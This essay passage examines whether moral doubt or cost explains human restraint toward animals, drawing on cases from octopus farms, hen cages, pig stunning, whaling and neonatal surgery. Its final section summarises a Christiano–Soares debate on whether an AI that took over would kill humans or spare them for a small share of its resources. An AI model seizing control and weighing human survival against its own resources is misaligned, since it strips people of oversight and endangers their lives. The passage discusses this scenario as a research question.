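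A lawmaker could justify banning farms first. A farmed octopus spends its whole life in a tank, whereas a wild one suffers at people's hands only when they catch and kill it. Farming also requires catching fish for feed. But these reasons don't explain why the same laws don't regulate how fishing crews kill octopuses, often by clubbing them or letting them suffocate.

### Cephalopods in laboratories

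The European Union's Directive 2010/63 has protected cephalopods in laboratories since 2013. Researchers need authorisation for a project that might cause pain, must use anaesthetics where appropriate, and must consider whether they could do without the animals. This is level 2 restraint, with some limits on use. Britain had already extended its own law to one species, the common octopus, in 1993.

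The rules imposed a fairly small burden because few laboratories keep cephalopods. They also cover nautiluses, for which there was very little evidence of sentience and which still satisfy only one of the eight LSE criteria. This is one of the clearest cases in which restraint was a small burden and the evidence was weak, and the animals were protected, as the cost view predicts. But a precautionary approach would also extend protection from octopuses to their less studied relatives, as Birch's does in some cases, so taking doubt seriously could have produced the same result.

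The exclusion of decapods counts against the precautionary explanation. In 2005 the European Food Safety Authority, the EU's scientific adviser on food and farm animals, recommended that the new law protect decapods as well as cephalopods. The Commission included them in its proposal, but the final directive left them out. Crabs and shrimps are far more common than octopuses in laboratories and environmental testing, so covering them would have meant more work. But the evidence for decapods was weaker at the time, and the extra work was probably not enormous, so the case doesn't clearly support either prediction.

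### Chimpanzees and cosmetics

The United States gave up invasive research on chimpanzees within about four years of an official review. In December 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, concluded that most biomedical research on chimpanzees was unnecessary. It proposed that scientists use them only if no other method would work, they couldn't ethically do the research on people, and forgoing it would significantly slow work on a serious disease. Its committee saw possible exceptions, and split evenly on whether scientists needed chimpanzees to develop a vaccine against hepatitis C.

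The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, accepted the report. In 2013 it decided to retire all but about 50 of its chimpanzees, and in 2015 it decided to retire the rest. That year the Fish and Wildlife Service also classified captive chimpanzees as endangered, so researchers needed a permit for anything that might harm them.

This was level 4 restraint, and it meant giving something up. But by 2011 American laboratories held fewer than a thousand chimpanzees, which were expensive to keep, and scientists in most fields had found alternatives to them. The committee said that research on an animal so close to humans needed greater justification, but it mainly asked whether science still needed chimpanzees.

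Other primates have not had the same protection. American laboratories used about 76,000 monkeys and other nonhuman primates in 2017, a record at the time. Scientists don't seriously doubt that monkeys feel pain, but research on vaccines and the brain relies on them much more than on chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also resemble us more closely, and that could have protected them even if research had needed both equally.

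The EU took much longer to stop companies from testing cosmetics on animals. Under a 1993 law, the sale of cosmetics with ingredients newly tested on animals would have been banned from 1998 if alternative tests were ready. They weren't, and the EU postponed the ban twice. It ended animal tests of finished products in 2004 and of ingredients in 2009, and the last part of the sales ban took effect in March 2013.

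Companies had to give up some ingredients, but they could keep selling cosmetics made with ingredients they had already tested. Cosmetics testing also used few animals, about 9,000 in EU laboratories in 2004, compared with some 12 million a year for all scientific purposes. Despite the ban, EU chemicals law can still require animal tests on an ingredient to protect the factory workers who handle it. The EU's General Court upheld this in 2023, even for ingredients used only in cosmetics.

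In both cases restraint came after scientists had developed substitutes, though for cosmetics these were incomplete. The EU had tied its earlier deadlines to progress on alternative tests. It brought in the last part of the sales ban in 2013, even though some animal tests, such as those for reproductive harm or harm from repeated doses, still had no full replacement. The evidence that rabbits feel pain when a chemical burns their eyes was no stronger in 2013 than in 1993.

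### Hen cages and sow crates

The EU decided in 1999 to ban barren battery cages, which contain little except wire, food and water. Farmers had until 2012 to replace them. "Enriched" cages remain legal if they give each hen at least 750 square centimetres, about a fifth more than a sheet of A4 paper, along with a nest, a perch and somewhere to scratch.

This reform is evidence against a simple version of the cost view. Replacing the cages of hundreds of millions of hens was expensive, and governments required it anyway. But the ban took effect 47 years after the Brambell committee described the problems of confinement, and the 13 years' notice gave many farmers time to wear out their old equipment before buying new.

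About 135.2 million hens, or 34.5% of the EU's flock, were still in enriched cages in 2025, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages*. Most EU hens already live outside cages because of national laws, supermarket policies and shoppers who pay more. In Spain, half the eggs people eat come from cage-free hens (Infobae's *Adiós a las gallinas enjauladas* (2026)).

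Getting the rest out has been slow. A citizens' petition called "End the Cage Age" gathered about 1.4 million signatures, and in June 2021 the European Commission promised to propose a ban on cages for hens, sows, calves, rabbits and other farmed animals by the end of 2023. It missed the deadline and declined to set another. On 25 November 2026 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had failed to act by not updating its timetable, but the court set no deadline for a new timetable (General Court of the European Union, *European citizens’ initiative ‘End the Cage Age’*, 2026). The Commission could escape the obligation by formally withdrawing its promise, according to UA.News' *EU court finds Commission inactive on cage ban*, though it has told campaigners that it doesn't intend to.

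A leaked draft would give existing egg producers 12 years to stop using cages, which could put the deadline in 2040. In late November 2026 the Commission was expected to present its formal proposal on 9 December. Proposals on pigs are due in the second quarter of 2027 (Mediafax's *Sfârșitul creșterii animalelor în cuști*), and calves, rabbits, ducks and geese still have no timetable.

Defra has proposed a faster timetable for England, banning new enriched cages from January 2027 and phasing out existing ones by January 2032. Its consultation closed in March 2026 with about 39,000 responses, and ministers promised a decision before the end of the year.

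The rules for sows have changed in a similar way. Farmers confined pregnant sows in narrow stalls, which Fred Peart left out of his codes in 1966. The stalls remained legal in Britain until 1999, and the EU restricted them from 2013. Farmers in England may still put a sow in a farrowing crate, a metal frame in which she can't turn around, while she gives birth and nurses her piglets.

The government says it will work with farmers to replace farrowing crates. Vet Times' *‘Welfare washing’ warning issued over farrowing crate transition* (2026) reports that one option would still confine sows for the days around birth, and that two veterinary associations have suggested a transition of up to 15 years. Seven welfare organisations want farmers to move straight to pens without confinement. They argue that this would add little to costs, and that farmers who first buy temporary crates may later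 have to replace those too.

All of these reforms stay at level 2, because a hen in a barn still lays eggs for people until they kill her.

### What it costs to take a hen out of a cage

FarmingUK's *British egg farmers face cheaper import threat under proposed cage ban* (2026) puts the extra cost of barn eggs, from hens that live loose in a building, at 5p to 8p a dozen. A commercial hen lays about 300 eggs a year, or 25 dozen, so keeping her in a barn instead of a cage costs an extra £1.25 to £2.00 a year.

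Let h be the extra wrong of keeping her in the cage for that year, if she matters morally, and let c be £2. Anyone who understands the choice and refuses to pay is acting as though p × h were less than £2. What this says about h depends on the person's credence:

| Credence that the hen matters (p) | Highest value of h at which refusing makes sense |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | £2.22 |
| 0.5 | £4 |
| 0.1 | £20 |
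| 0.01 | £200 |

Someone nearly certain that hens matter must value the harm of a year in a cage at little more than half a penny a day, and someone who thinks the harm would be as bad as losing £200 must put the chance that hens matter below 1%. Few informed people would openly defend either position.

EU figures give similar results. The leaked draft estimates that production costs would rise by about 0.3 euro cents per egg, of which 0.1 would pay for ending the killing of male chicks. The remaining 0.2 cents comes to 60 cents per hen per year. The industry's estimates are much higher. Infobae reports that producers expect to invest at least €10 billion across the EU. If all of it went on new housing for the 135.2 million caged hens, it would come to about €74 per hen. Spread over 20 years, ignoring interest and running costs, that is €3.70 a year, or a cent a day.

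People may refuse to pay for other reasons. Barns have problems of their own, such as hens pecking each other, so a buyer may doubt that hens are much better off there. Many people buying a cake don't know how its eggs were produced. A farmer who pays for better housing when competitors don't may lose sales to them, which is why British producers want any ban to cover imported eggs too.

Compassion in World Farming's *End the Cage Age for UK hens* says almost six million British hens live in cages, so housing them all in barns would cost up to £12 million a year. But the possible wrong is also six million times as large as it is for one hen. Multiplying both sides of p × h > c by the number of animals doesn't change whether the condition holds, so an agent that followed it would treat an industry of six million hens just as it treated a single hen, if the cost per hen were the same. In practice,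 lawmakers ban octopus farms easily while there are none, but hesitate to ban cages because there are so many. They seem to weigh the total loss to people who can organise and object more than the loss per animal.

### Carbon dioxide and pigs

Slaughterhouses in England and Wales stun about 90% of pigs with high concentrations of carbon dioxide, which makes them panic and struggle for breath before they lose consciousness. The government accepts that this hurts. Defra's *New plans to end carbon dioxide stunning of pigs to prevent suffering* (2026) calls pigs "highly sentient", and the chair of Defra's advisory committee calls continued use of the gas "ethically unacceptable" when better methods are legal and available.

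According to a report commissioned by a farming body and cited in FarmingUK's *Government moves to ban CO2 pig stunning over animal welfare fears*, stunning a pig costs about 42p with carbon dioxide, £1.11 with electricity and £1.49 with argon. The alternatives cost 69p or £1.07 more per pig, or roughly a penny per kilogram of meat. On these figures, a slaughterhouse that accepts that pigs matter but refuses to pay the extra 69p is acting as though sparing a pig the distress of carbon dioxide stunning were worth less than that.

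In 2003, the government's advisers asked for the practice to end within five years. Ministers did not propose a ban until October 2026, and were still consulting on it in November. Neither prediction easily explains the delay, since the evidence was strong and the cost per pig was small. The cost view explains it better if we count the initial investment. New equipment is expensive, production lines may run more slowly, and the European Commission has no current plans for a similar ban, so British processors fear cheaper competition from abroad. They also question whether the alternatives work well at commercial scale.

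### Animals that welfare laws leave out

Lawmakers have chosen which animals to protect since the first modern cruelty laws. Britain's Cruel Treatment of Cattle Act of 1822 allowed magistrates to fine people who cruelly beat or mistreated horses, cattle or sheep. It didn't cover dogs or cats, and judges decided that "cattle" didn't include bulls. People could be fined for beating an ox but could still set dogs on a bull for entertainment. An ox is a castrated bull, so the difference in protection can't be explained by how much each animal could feel. Parliament had already rejected several bills against bull-baiting, and it didn't extend the law to bulls and dogs until 1835.

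The Cruelty to Animals Act of 1876 required a licence for painful experiments on live vertebrates and expressly excluded invertebrates. Scientists had to meet additional conditions to use a dog, cat, horse, donkey or mule, but not to use a pig or a rat. The exclusion of invertebrates roughly matched the evidence of the time, but the extra protection for cats and horses reflected people's affections more than any difference in the animals' capacity to suffer.

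American law on humane slaughter leaves out the animals that people use most. The Humane Methods of Slaughter Act of 1958 requires slaughterhouses to make livestock insensible to pain before killing them, but the Department of Agriculture doesn't count poultry as livestock under the Act. Americans kill more than nine billion chickens each year, well over nine-tenths of all the land animals they slaughter. The exclusion remains even though the evidence that birds feel pain has grown much stronger since 1958.

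The Animal Welfare Act sets standards for animals in laboratories, zoos and some businesses. After Congress extended it to warm-blooded animals in 1970, the Department of Agriculture excluded rats, mice and birds by regulation. In 2000, the department settled a lawsuit from campaigners by agreeing to reconsider. Two years later, Congress amended the Act to exclude birds, rats and mice bred for research. The department did not issue standards for birds not bred for research until 2023.

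Rats and mice make up the great majority of mammals in American laboratories. Larry Carbone, a laboratory veterinarian, estimated in 2021 that laboratories used about 111 million a year, or more than 99% of the total, though others think his figure is far too high. Research organisations objected to the expense and paperwork of covering them. They also pointed out that laboratories with federal health funding must follow separate rules that protect rodents, but those rules don't cover many private laboratories.

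Many American states have a broader exemption. Their cruelty laws don't apply to "customary", "accepted" or "normal" farming practices, so a farmer who cuts off piglets' tails without anaesthetic breaks no law if enough other farmers do the same. In effect, the industry sets its own legal standard. In 2008 the Supreme Court of New Jersey struck down a similar rule, under which any "routine husbandry practice" counted as humane if agricultural and veterinary colleges commonly taught it. The court held that state officials couldn't leave the question to custom in this way, but it let stand the rules that allowed farmers to keep sows in crates.

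These exclusions are hard to derive from evidence of sentience. A law based on that evidence would cover rats before lizards and chickens before octopuses. The exclusions match the scale on which people use each animal much better, although rats and chickens are also less popular than dogs and horses.

### How people vote and what they buy

In November 2018, 63% of California voters approved Proposition 12, which required farmers to keep hens cage-free and give each breeding sow at least 24 square feet. It also banned the sale of eggs, pork and veal from farms that didn't meet its standards, including farms in other states.

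In September 2022, 63% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to end intensive livestock farming. It would have required farmers to meet at least the 2018 organic standards, with up to 25 years to comply, and applied similar rules to imports. In November 2024, about 85% of voters in Sonoma County, a farming area north of San Francisco, rejected Measure J, which would have closed the county's large livestock farms within three years.

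| Ballot | What it would change | In favour | What people bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2018 | More space, no hen cages | 63% | Fewer than one American hen in five lived outside a cage |
| Switzerland, 2022 | Organic standards for all livestock | 37% | Organic goods made up about 11% of food sales |
| Sonoma County, 2024 | Closure of large farms | 15% | No label tells shoppers the size of the farm |

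Support fell as the proposals required more, which the cost view predicts. But the three votes had different electorates and asked different questions, and the Sonoma campaign was partly about whether local family farms would survive. The American figure for hens is national, so it's only a rough guide to what Californians bought.

People also voted for higher standards more often than they paid for them. They may value animals less than their votes suggest, since a single vote almost never decides the result and so almost never changes what the voter pays. But a person who cares about hens could also sensibly refuse to pay alone and vote for a rule that makes everybody pay, because one shopper's carton of eggs makes very little difference to how farmers keep hens, while a law changes the whole market. California's result is evidence that a majority will accept a modest cost for animals,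 provided everyone shares it.

### The cases side by side

The delays in this table start from an official acceptance of the problem or, if there was none, from a major scientific finding. Some of the starting dates are debatable.

| Case | Evidence of sentience | Cost of restraint | Level | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octopus farming, Washington and California | Very strong | Almost none | 4 | 3 years |
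| Octopus fishing | Very strong | High | 0 | No restraint yet |
| Cephalopods in EU laboratories | Good for octopuses, weak for nautiluses | Low | 2 | 8 years |
| Decapods in EU laboratories | Weaker in 2005, strong for crabs by 2021 | Low to moderate | 0 | 21 years so far |
| Chimpanzee research, United States | Very strong | Moderate and falling | 4 | 4 years |
| Cosmetics testing, EU | Strong | Moderate | 4, with exceptions | 20 years |
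| Barren hen cages, EU | Strong | High | 2 | 47 years |
| Carbon dioxide stunning of pigs, Britain | Strong | Low per pig, large investment | 1, with 2 proposed | 23 years so far |
| Poultry under US slaughter law | Strong | High | 0 | 61 years since Brambell |
| Laboratory-bred rats and mice, US Animal Welfare Act | Strong | High | 0 under this Act | 56 years since the 1970 Act |
| Farmed fish at slaughter, worldwide | Substantial | Often unknown | Mostly 0 | 23 years so far |

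Where the evidence is strong and restraint is expensive, people have mostly either done nothing or taken decades to adopt a milder method. The cases that reached level 4 involved few animals, a ready substitute or an industry that hardly existed. This pattern supports the cost view. Whaling looks like an exception because governments restrained a large existing industry, but that restraint had other causes.

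Evidence seems to help an animal win recognition. Lawmakers rarely protect an animal before scientists have made a case for it. The EU added cephalopods to its laboratory rules after an official review, and Britain added crabs to its sentience law after one too. Cost seems to do more than evidence to determine how much an animal's treatment changes. But people sometimes accept a high cost if they can spread it over many years, as they did with the ban on barren cages.

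These cases call for caution because they are not a random sample. Campaigners choose battles they think they can win, so reforms that require little sacrifice may succeed partly because more people push for them. Famous victories are also easier to find than bills that died in committee, and most of the cases come from Europe and North America, although Asia farms most of the world's fish.

Cost is even harder to measure than evidence. Industries have reasons to exaggerate it before a ban, and governments have reasons to play it down. The EU's and the egg producers' estimates of the cost of taking a hen out of a cage differ about six-fold. Restraint can also lower its own cost. Cosmetics companies had more reason to develop animal-free tests once they knew a deadline was coming, so a reform that looks moderately expensive in the table may have looked very expensive when lawmakers first voted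 for it.

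## Separating moral doubt from other causes of restraint

People mostly hold back from harming animals when they lose little by doing so, but we can't tell from this pattern why they hold back, or what happens to their moral doubt when they don't. Psychologists have studied the second question in people who eat meat.

### What a meal does to beliefs about a cow

Most people like animals and disapprove of hurting them, yet most people eat them. Psychologists call this the meat paradox. People can ease the conflict by deciding that animals matter less or feel less.

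Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, gave some people dried beef to eat and others dried nuts, then asked them about a cow. Those who had eaten beef felt less obliged to care about animals in general and gave the cow a lower moral status. Eating beef affected the cow's moral status directly, but lowered ratings of its ability to suffer only indirectly.

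In the first of three studies in *Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012), 63 Australian students who ate meat rated 32 animals on ten mental capacities, such as pain, fear and memory, and said how willing they would be to eat each one. The more mind they saw in an animal, the less willing they were to eat it (a correlation of −0.42, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). This does not show whether people eat certain animals because they see less mind in them, or see less mind in them because they eat them.

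The second study tested whether learning that an animal will be eaten leads people to attribute less of a mind to it. Sixty-six meat-eaters saw pictures of a cow and a sheep on grass. They read that one would move to other paddocks and that the other would go to an abattoir and end up in supermarkets. They then rated each animal on 15 mental capacities, from 1 (definitely lacks it) to 7 (definitely has it). The grazing animal averaged 4.30 and the one bound for the abattoir 4.08, a gap of 0.40 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary).

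In the third study, 120 students rated the mind of a cow or a sheep. Later, with a plate of food in front of them, they wrote an essay about how meat reaches the shops. Half expected to taste roast beef or lamb, and half expected to taste apples. All of them then rated the other animal. The average rating hardly changed among students expecting apples, from 4.40 to 4.38, but fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among those expecting meat. Students whose ratings fell further also reported slightly less bad feeling, which fits the idea that attributing less of a mind to the animal made the meal more comfortable.

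*Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the first two studies, but not the third, with 959 American meat-eaters and found similar results. Ratings of animals' minds correlated at −0.45 with willingness to eat them, and the abattoir story lowered mind ratings from 4.81 to 4.66 (d = 0.30). In both versions of the second study, participants always rated the animal bound for the abattoir second, so they might have given it lower scores out of boredom. The students in the apple group also rated two animals and their scores stayed level, which counts against this explanation.

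If people lower their ratings to protect their own meals, the effect should be weaker in people who don't eat meat. Urban, Beran and colleagues (2022), in *Don't mind meat (replication of Study 2 from Bastian et al., 2012)*, registered a plan to test this.

The effect seems real but small. The scale runs from 1 (certainty that an animal lacks a capacity) to 7 (certainty that it has it), so subtracting 1 and dividing by 6 turns a score into a rough credence. In the replication, the average credence falls from 0.635 to 0.61. If h is 100, the expected wrong falls from 63.5 to 61, which would change a decision only if the burden of sparing the animal were between those two figures. The conversion is crude because the average combines ratings of pain with ratings of planning and pride. Still, a change of this size cannot explain why people who believe cows have minds still eat beef.

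In their replication, Jacobs and colleagues also compared people instead of animals. People who saw more mind in animals tended to say they would feel worse about eating them (a correlation of 0.25), but they were hardly less willing to do it (−0.06).

### Evidence that counts for less

People can also accept that an animal has a mind but give this little weight. In *When meat gets personal, animals' minds matter less*, Piazza and Loughnan (2016) first asked 59 Americans to imagine that scientists on another planet discover a species called trablans, and that one scientist proposes hunting them although the expedition has enough food. Most participants voted against the hunt even when trablans were described as too dull to learn simple rules (61%), but many more did when trablans were described as clever (94%).

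In the second study, 143 British pork-eaters read that pigs, tapirs or trablans were cleverer or duller than dogs. They then said how wrong it was to eat the animal, and how bad and guilty they would feel about eating it and about its treatment. The third study used only pigs. Its 117 participants answered either for themselves or for John, an imaginary man who loves bacon and owns a dog. The table gives average moral standing on a scale from 0 to 100.

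| Animal and point of view | Described as dull | Described as clever | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs, own view (second study) | 44 | 53 | 0.38 |
| Tapirs, own view | 62 | 78 | 0.71 |
| Trablans, own view | 54 | 77 | 1.06 |
| Pigs, own view (third study) | 33 | 43 | 0.40 |
| Pigs, John's view | 29 | 60 | 1.29 |

Participants believed what they read about pigs, since they rated pigs described as clever as far more intelligent. But when pork-eaters gave their own views, the rise in moral standing was not large enough to rule out chance in either study. They expected the same facts to affect John about three times as much.

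The second study found a smaller effect for pigs than for the other animals, but the difference could be due to chance. In the third study the difference was statistically significant, and it appeared again in a further sample of 168 people. It could still have arisen because participants overestimated how easily other people change their minds. The experiments also varied intelligence, which Birch insists is not the same as sentience. Someone could reasonably believe that a less intelligent pig suffers as much as a more intelligent one, and so have no reason to rate them differently. But the same reasoning applies to tapirs, and participants did rate tapirs differently depending on their intelligence.

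Other work suggests that a less intellectual approach can move people to feel for an animal they eat. Wang and Basso's *Animals are friends not food* reports six experiments in which participants felt guiltier and liked the idea of pork less when pigs were portrayed as more human. These findings concern attitudes, and people who feel guilty may still buy pork.

### Not wanting to know

People can disregard evidence most easily if they never see it. *Unpalatable truths* (Leach, Piazza and colleagues, 2022) found that, among 311 British meat-eaters, those more committed to eating meat were more likely to agree with statements about avoiding information on farmed animals' minds, such as "I would rather not know about food-animals' sentience" (a correlation of 0.26).

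Two further studies offered a total of 429 people articles about clever or dull pigs and dogs. More committed meat-eaters were less interested in the articles about clever pigs, but commitment made no difference to interest in the articles about clever dogs. The more committed meat-eaters were not clearly drawn to the articles about dull pigs, so they seemed to be avoiding a challenge more than looking for reassurance.

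The last two studies recorded behaviour. As 707 people browsed what they took to be an ordinary website, windows popped up with facts about the minds of either farmed animals or pets. The more committed people were to meat, the faster they closed the windows about farmed animals, but again this pattern did not appear for pets. Commitment did not clearly predict whether people clicked a link to read more, perhaps because so few did.

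Memory may work in a similar way. In the first experiment of *Are we smart enough to remember how smart animals are?*, participants recalled on average 0.39 more facts suggesting that dogs have minds than facts suggesting that they don't. For pigs, they recalled almost equal numbers of each. Individual scores varied far more than this, so the result is at most a hint.

Leach and colleagues' results are modest, and they do not claim that people avoid the facts deliberately. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variation between people, and it does not establish causation because participants' taste for meat was not randomly assigned. Participants were generally more interested in intelligent animals than in less intelligent ones, so most people were not avoiding the subject.

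Avoidance is different from ignorance. Someone who closes a web page about pigs because of what they might learn already suspects something is wrong, and avoids finding out so they can keep eating pork.

### Changing moral beliefs directly

These experiments change what people believe about an animal or what they are about to eat. A direct test of moral uncertainty would raise or lower people's confidence that a pig's feelings matter morally, without changing their beliefs about what the pig feels, and then measure what they buy at a fixed price.

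A classroom experiment at the University of California, Riverside, comes fairly close to separating moral doubt from other causes of restraint. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer reported in 2020 on 1,143 students in four large philosophy classes. Half read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism, and some of them also watched a video. The other half discussed giving to charity. Afterwards, 43% of the first group and 29% of the second agreed that it is unethical to eat meat from factory farms. Receipts from campus restaurants showed that the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and stayed at 52% in the second. A later study with new classes found a similar fall.

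Moral belief can therefore change what people do, at least for a few weeks and when another dish is available at the same counter. But the students heard an argument for only one side, and it may have convinced some of them. We can't tell from the receipts whether anyone skipped the burger because they were unsure whether eating meat is wrong.

### Affection, campaigns and dying industries

Moral doubt is only one of several possible reasons people spare animals. Another is affection. Caviola and Capraro (2020) point out in *Liking but devaluing animals* that people value humans above all other animals, and some animal species above others. In January 2024, South Korea's parliament voted to ban the breeding and slaughter of dogs for meat from 2027. The law did nothing for pigs, although the evidence that pigs suffer is about as good as the evidence that dogs do. Many Koreans keep dogs as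 pets, and most had already stopped eating them.

That last fact suggests another rival explanation, which is that governments find it easier to close an industry already in decline. Britain banned fur farming in 2000, when only about a dozen mink farms were left, and gave public morality as the reason. Shops could still sell imported fur. The moral reason may have been sincere, but it had not been enough to close the farms when there were hundreds of them.

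Organised campaigns differ from the other rival explanations because they can either spread moral concern to people in power or change the law without it. A campaigner may persuade a minister that hens suffer, or only that the campaign's supporters will vote on the issue. The law changes after a campaign in both cases, so we cannot tell from the timing alone whether anyone in power acted on moral doubt.

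### Whaling

Whaling is the most promising case for moral concern as a cause of restraint. Most countries that hunted whales commercially have stopped, even though whaling was once a large industry and people don't keep whales as pets.

A cheap substitute for whale oil came first but did not save whales, because a substitute reduces killing only if nobody finds another use for the animal. In the 1840s American whalers had more than 700 ships, and much of their oil went into lamps. Kerosene took over that market from the 1860s, and the American fleet shrank. But Norwegian whalers developed steam-powered boats and exploding harpoons, which let them catch faster species, and chemists later found a way to turn whale oil into margarine. Whalers killed nearly 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century.

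In 1946 the main whaling countries signed a convention to conserve whales so that the industry could develop in an orderly way. The convention created the International Whaling Commission, which set a single Antarctic quota in "blue whale units". One blue whale counted as two fin whales or six sei whales, roughly in line with the oil each gave. The quota was far too high. Antarctic blue whales fell to less than 1% of their original number. Britain, the Netherlands and Norway gave up Antarctic whaling during the 1960s, when it was no longer profitable. The world catch fell from about 80,000 whales a year in the early 1960s to well under half that by 1980.

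The moral campaign against whaling grew while the whaling industry shrank. Recordings of humpback song sold widely from 1970, and Greenpeace boats confronted Soviet whalers in 1975. A United Nations conference called for a ten-year halt in 1972, but the International Whaling Commission refused. In 1982 the commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Many of the countries in favour had no whalers, and some had joined the commission only recently. Supporters of the halt could point to uncertainty about how many whales were left. Acting on that uncertainty is a kind of precaution, but it doesn't involve doubt about whales' minds.

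Later events help to separate the causes. If governments had stopped only because whales were scarce, they would probably have resumed once a stock could withstand hunting. In 1994 the commission accepted its scientists' procedure for setting catches low enough to protect a stock. Minke whales were numerous enough to hunt under this procedure, but the commission has never used it. Philip Hammond, who chaired the scientific committee, had resigned in 1993 because the commission disregarded the committee's advice.

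Scarcity cannot explain this, and neither can the end of the market for whale oil, since some people still wanted to sell the meat. Moral objection explains it better, whether governments share the objection or only want to please voters who do. But a country without whalers gives up nothing by objecting. Among countries that still had a whaling industry, Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and Iceland in 2006, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to hunt in its own waters.

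Little of the moral concern was doubt about whether whales were sentient, because hardly anyone denied that they could feel the harpoon. Campaigners argued that whales were intelligent, sang and lived in close groups, which made killing them seem a greater wrong. These arguments raised h in the condition for restraint.

The closest thing to an argument from doubt came from an official Australian inquiry, which recommended in December 1978 that the country oppose whaling. It considered harpoons inhumane and gave weight to the possibility that whales are highly intelligent. Australia's last whaling station had closed a few weeks earlier because the business was failing.

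In Iceland, welfare evidence recently had an immediate effect on an active hunt. Official monitoring of the 2022 season found that about two in five fin whales did not die at once, and that some took up to two hours. The responsible minister suspended the hunt in June 2023. About ten weeks later the government let it resume under stricter rules, so restraint rose briefly to level 3 and then returned to level 2. The suspension was based on how long the whales took to die, and their sentience was not in dispute.

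Depleted stocks and lost markets explain most of the fall in the number of whales killed. Moral concern best explains why the whaling ban has lasted in countries that lose nothing by keeping it.

### Surgery on newborn babies

People are unsure how much animals feel and also give them low moral standing, so it is hard to tell which of these explains how people treat them. The case of newborn babies in the 1980s separates the two explanations, because law and custom fully protected babies and their parents loved them, but many doctors doubted that they felt pain.

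Birch tells the story of Jeffrey Lawson, a premature baby who had heart surgery in 1985 and died five weeks later. His mother, Jill, learned that he had been awake through hours of surgery, paralysed by a drug and given nothing for pain. The anaesthetist said Jeffrey had been too sick for powerful anaesthetics, and that in any case nobody had ever shown her that premature babies feel pain. Jill Lawson then discovered that operating on premature babies without pain relief was common, and began a public campaign.

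Kanwaljeet Anand and his colleagues in Oxford were already studying such operations. Their randomised trial, published in 1987, included 16 premature babies who needed surgery to close a blood vessel near the heart. All received a muscle relaxant and nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. Eight also received fentanyl, a strong painkiller. The babies without fentanyl had a much greater hormonal stress response and more problems with circulation and metabolism afterwards.

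The trial could not prove that babies felt pain, because stress hormones can rise without any conscious experience. Birch notes that Anand acknowledged this gap in a review written with Paul Hickey. Even so, in 1987 American associations of paediatricians and anaesthetists recommended pain relief for newborns, which they described as relatively safe, rather than asking for more proof as Fred Peart did over farm animals.

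This was two years after Jeffrey's death. Daily practice took longer to change, and even for babies it lagged behind what doctors believed. A 1988 survey of British children's anaesthetists found that most already believed newborns feel pain, but few routinely gave them strong painkillers after major operations. By 1995 most did.

The story is discouraging for anyone who hopes doubt will protect the weak. Nobody questioned that hurting a baby would be a serious wrong, so h was high, but many doctors still treated the lack of proof as a reason to go ahead. Evidently, doubt can work against those who may be suffering even when their moral standing is high.

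Doctors also feared that anaesthetics would kill small babies, which was a more respectable reason for withholding them. Birch thinks the kindest reading is that they took pain seriously but thought this danger greater. The trial changed that calculation. If pain relief makes surgery safer, c is below zero, and the condition p × h > c holds even for a doctor who is certain that babies feel nothing. The medical benefit may therefore explain the speed of the change better than concern that babies might feel pain. Birch doubts that the evidence would have been enough without the campaign, and other beings of uncertain sentience do not have mothers who can campaign for them.

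Doctors were far less cautious about babies in surgery than a British committee was about embryos in the same period. In 1984 the committee, led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, discussed a proposal to stop embryo research a few days before the 22nd day, so that no embryo could possibly feel pain. It settled on 14 days for other reasons. Birch points out that scientists could not keep an embryo alive in a dish for 14 days until 2016, so the limit hardly restricted anyone for more than 30 years.

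### Doubt, standing and cost

Setting newborns beside animals separates doubt about feeling from low standing.

| | Feeling accepted | Feeling doubted |
|---|---|---|
| **High moral standing** | Adult patients: doctors give anaesthesia as a matter of course | Newborns before 1987: doctors often gave little or none |
| **Low moral standing** | Pigs: slaughterhouses still stun most of them with carbon dioxide | Fish: most farmed fish die without stunning |

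Once doctors accepted that babies feel pain, the treatment of babies changed within about ten years. Resolving the doubt helped babies because their welfare already mattered a great deal to people. Officials accepted long ago that pigs feel pain, yet slaughterhouses still use gas that makes them gasp. For animals, the main obstacle seems to be how little their suffering weighs against what people want. Experimental results are consistent with this. Denial and avoidance both occur, but their measured effects are small, and believing that an animal has a mind can make little difference to whether people will eat it.

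Conduct alone doesn't show whether an agent gives an animal low standing or considers the cost of helping it high. An agent that refuses to pay a penny to spare a pig pain may think the pain trivial or value the penny highly, and p × h > c fails either way. Pain relief for babies also benefited the patients whom doctors were trying to save, whereas better stunning benefits the pig at someone else's expense. The treatment of fish can't show whether doubt or low standing matters more, because people doubt that fish are sentient and also give them low standing. The best test would be an animal that people already valued highly while its sentience was still in serious doubt, but people rarely feel much affection for animals they think feel nothing.

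## How much care for weaker beings human survival would require

Human treatment of animals may also give some reason for hope. People harm animals when they benefit from it, but they also spend money on nature reserves, rescue centres and better housing for hens, although no animal could force them to. A superintelligence that cared as little for humans as people care for animals might likewise keep humans alive, if this took a small enough share of its resources. How reassuring this is depends on the size of that share and on what the AI's care would consist of.

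### Christiano's millionth

In 2023 two AI researchers, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, debated this in the comments under Soares's essays. Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued that an AI indifferent to humans would kill them for their resources, and that AIs would not come to care about other minds by default. Christiano thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people and that humanity should try hard to avoid one. But he thought Soares was far too confident that an AI would care nothing for humans. His argument runs roughly as follows:

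1. Humans care a little about what weaker beings want, and would collectively devote more than a millionth of their resources to it.
2. Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, so it is strange to be confident that an AI would care a million times less.
3. By killing humans, an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources.
4. Even an AI that cared a million times less than humans do might therefore spare them.

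A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100. Christiano pointed out that people spend far more than that on many things, including showing respect for gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

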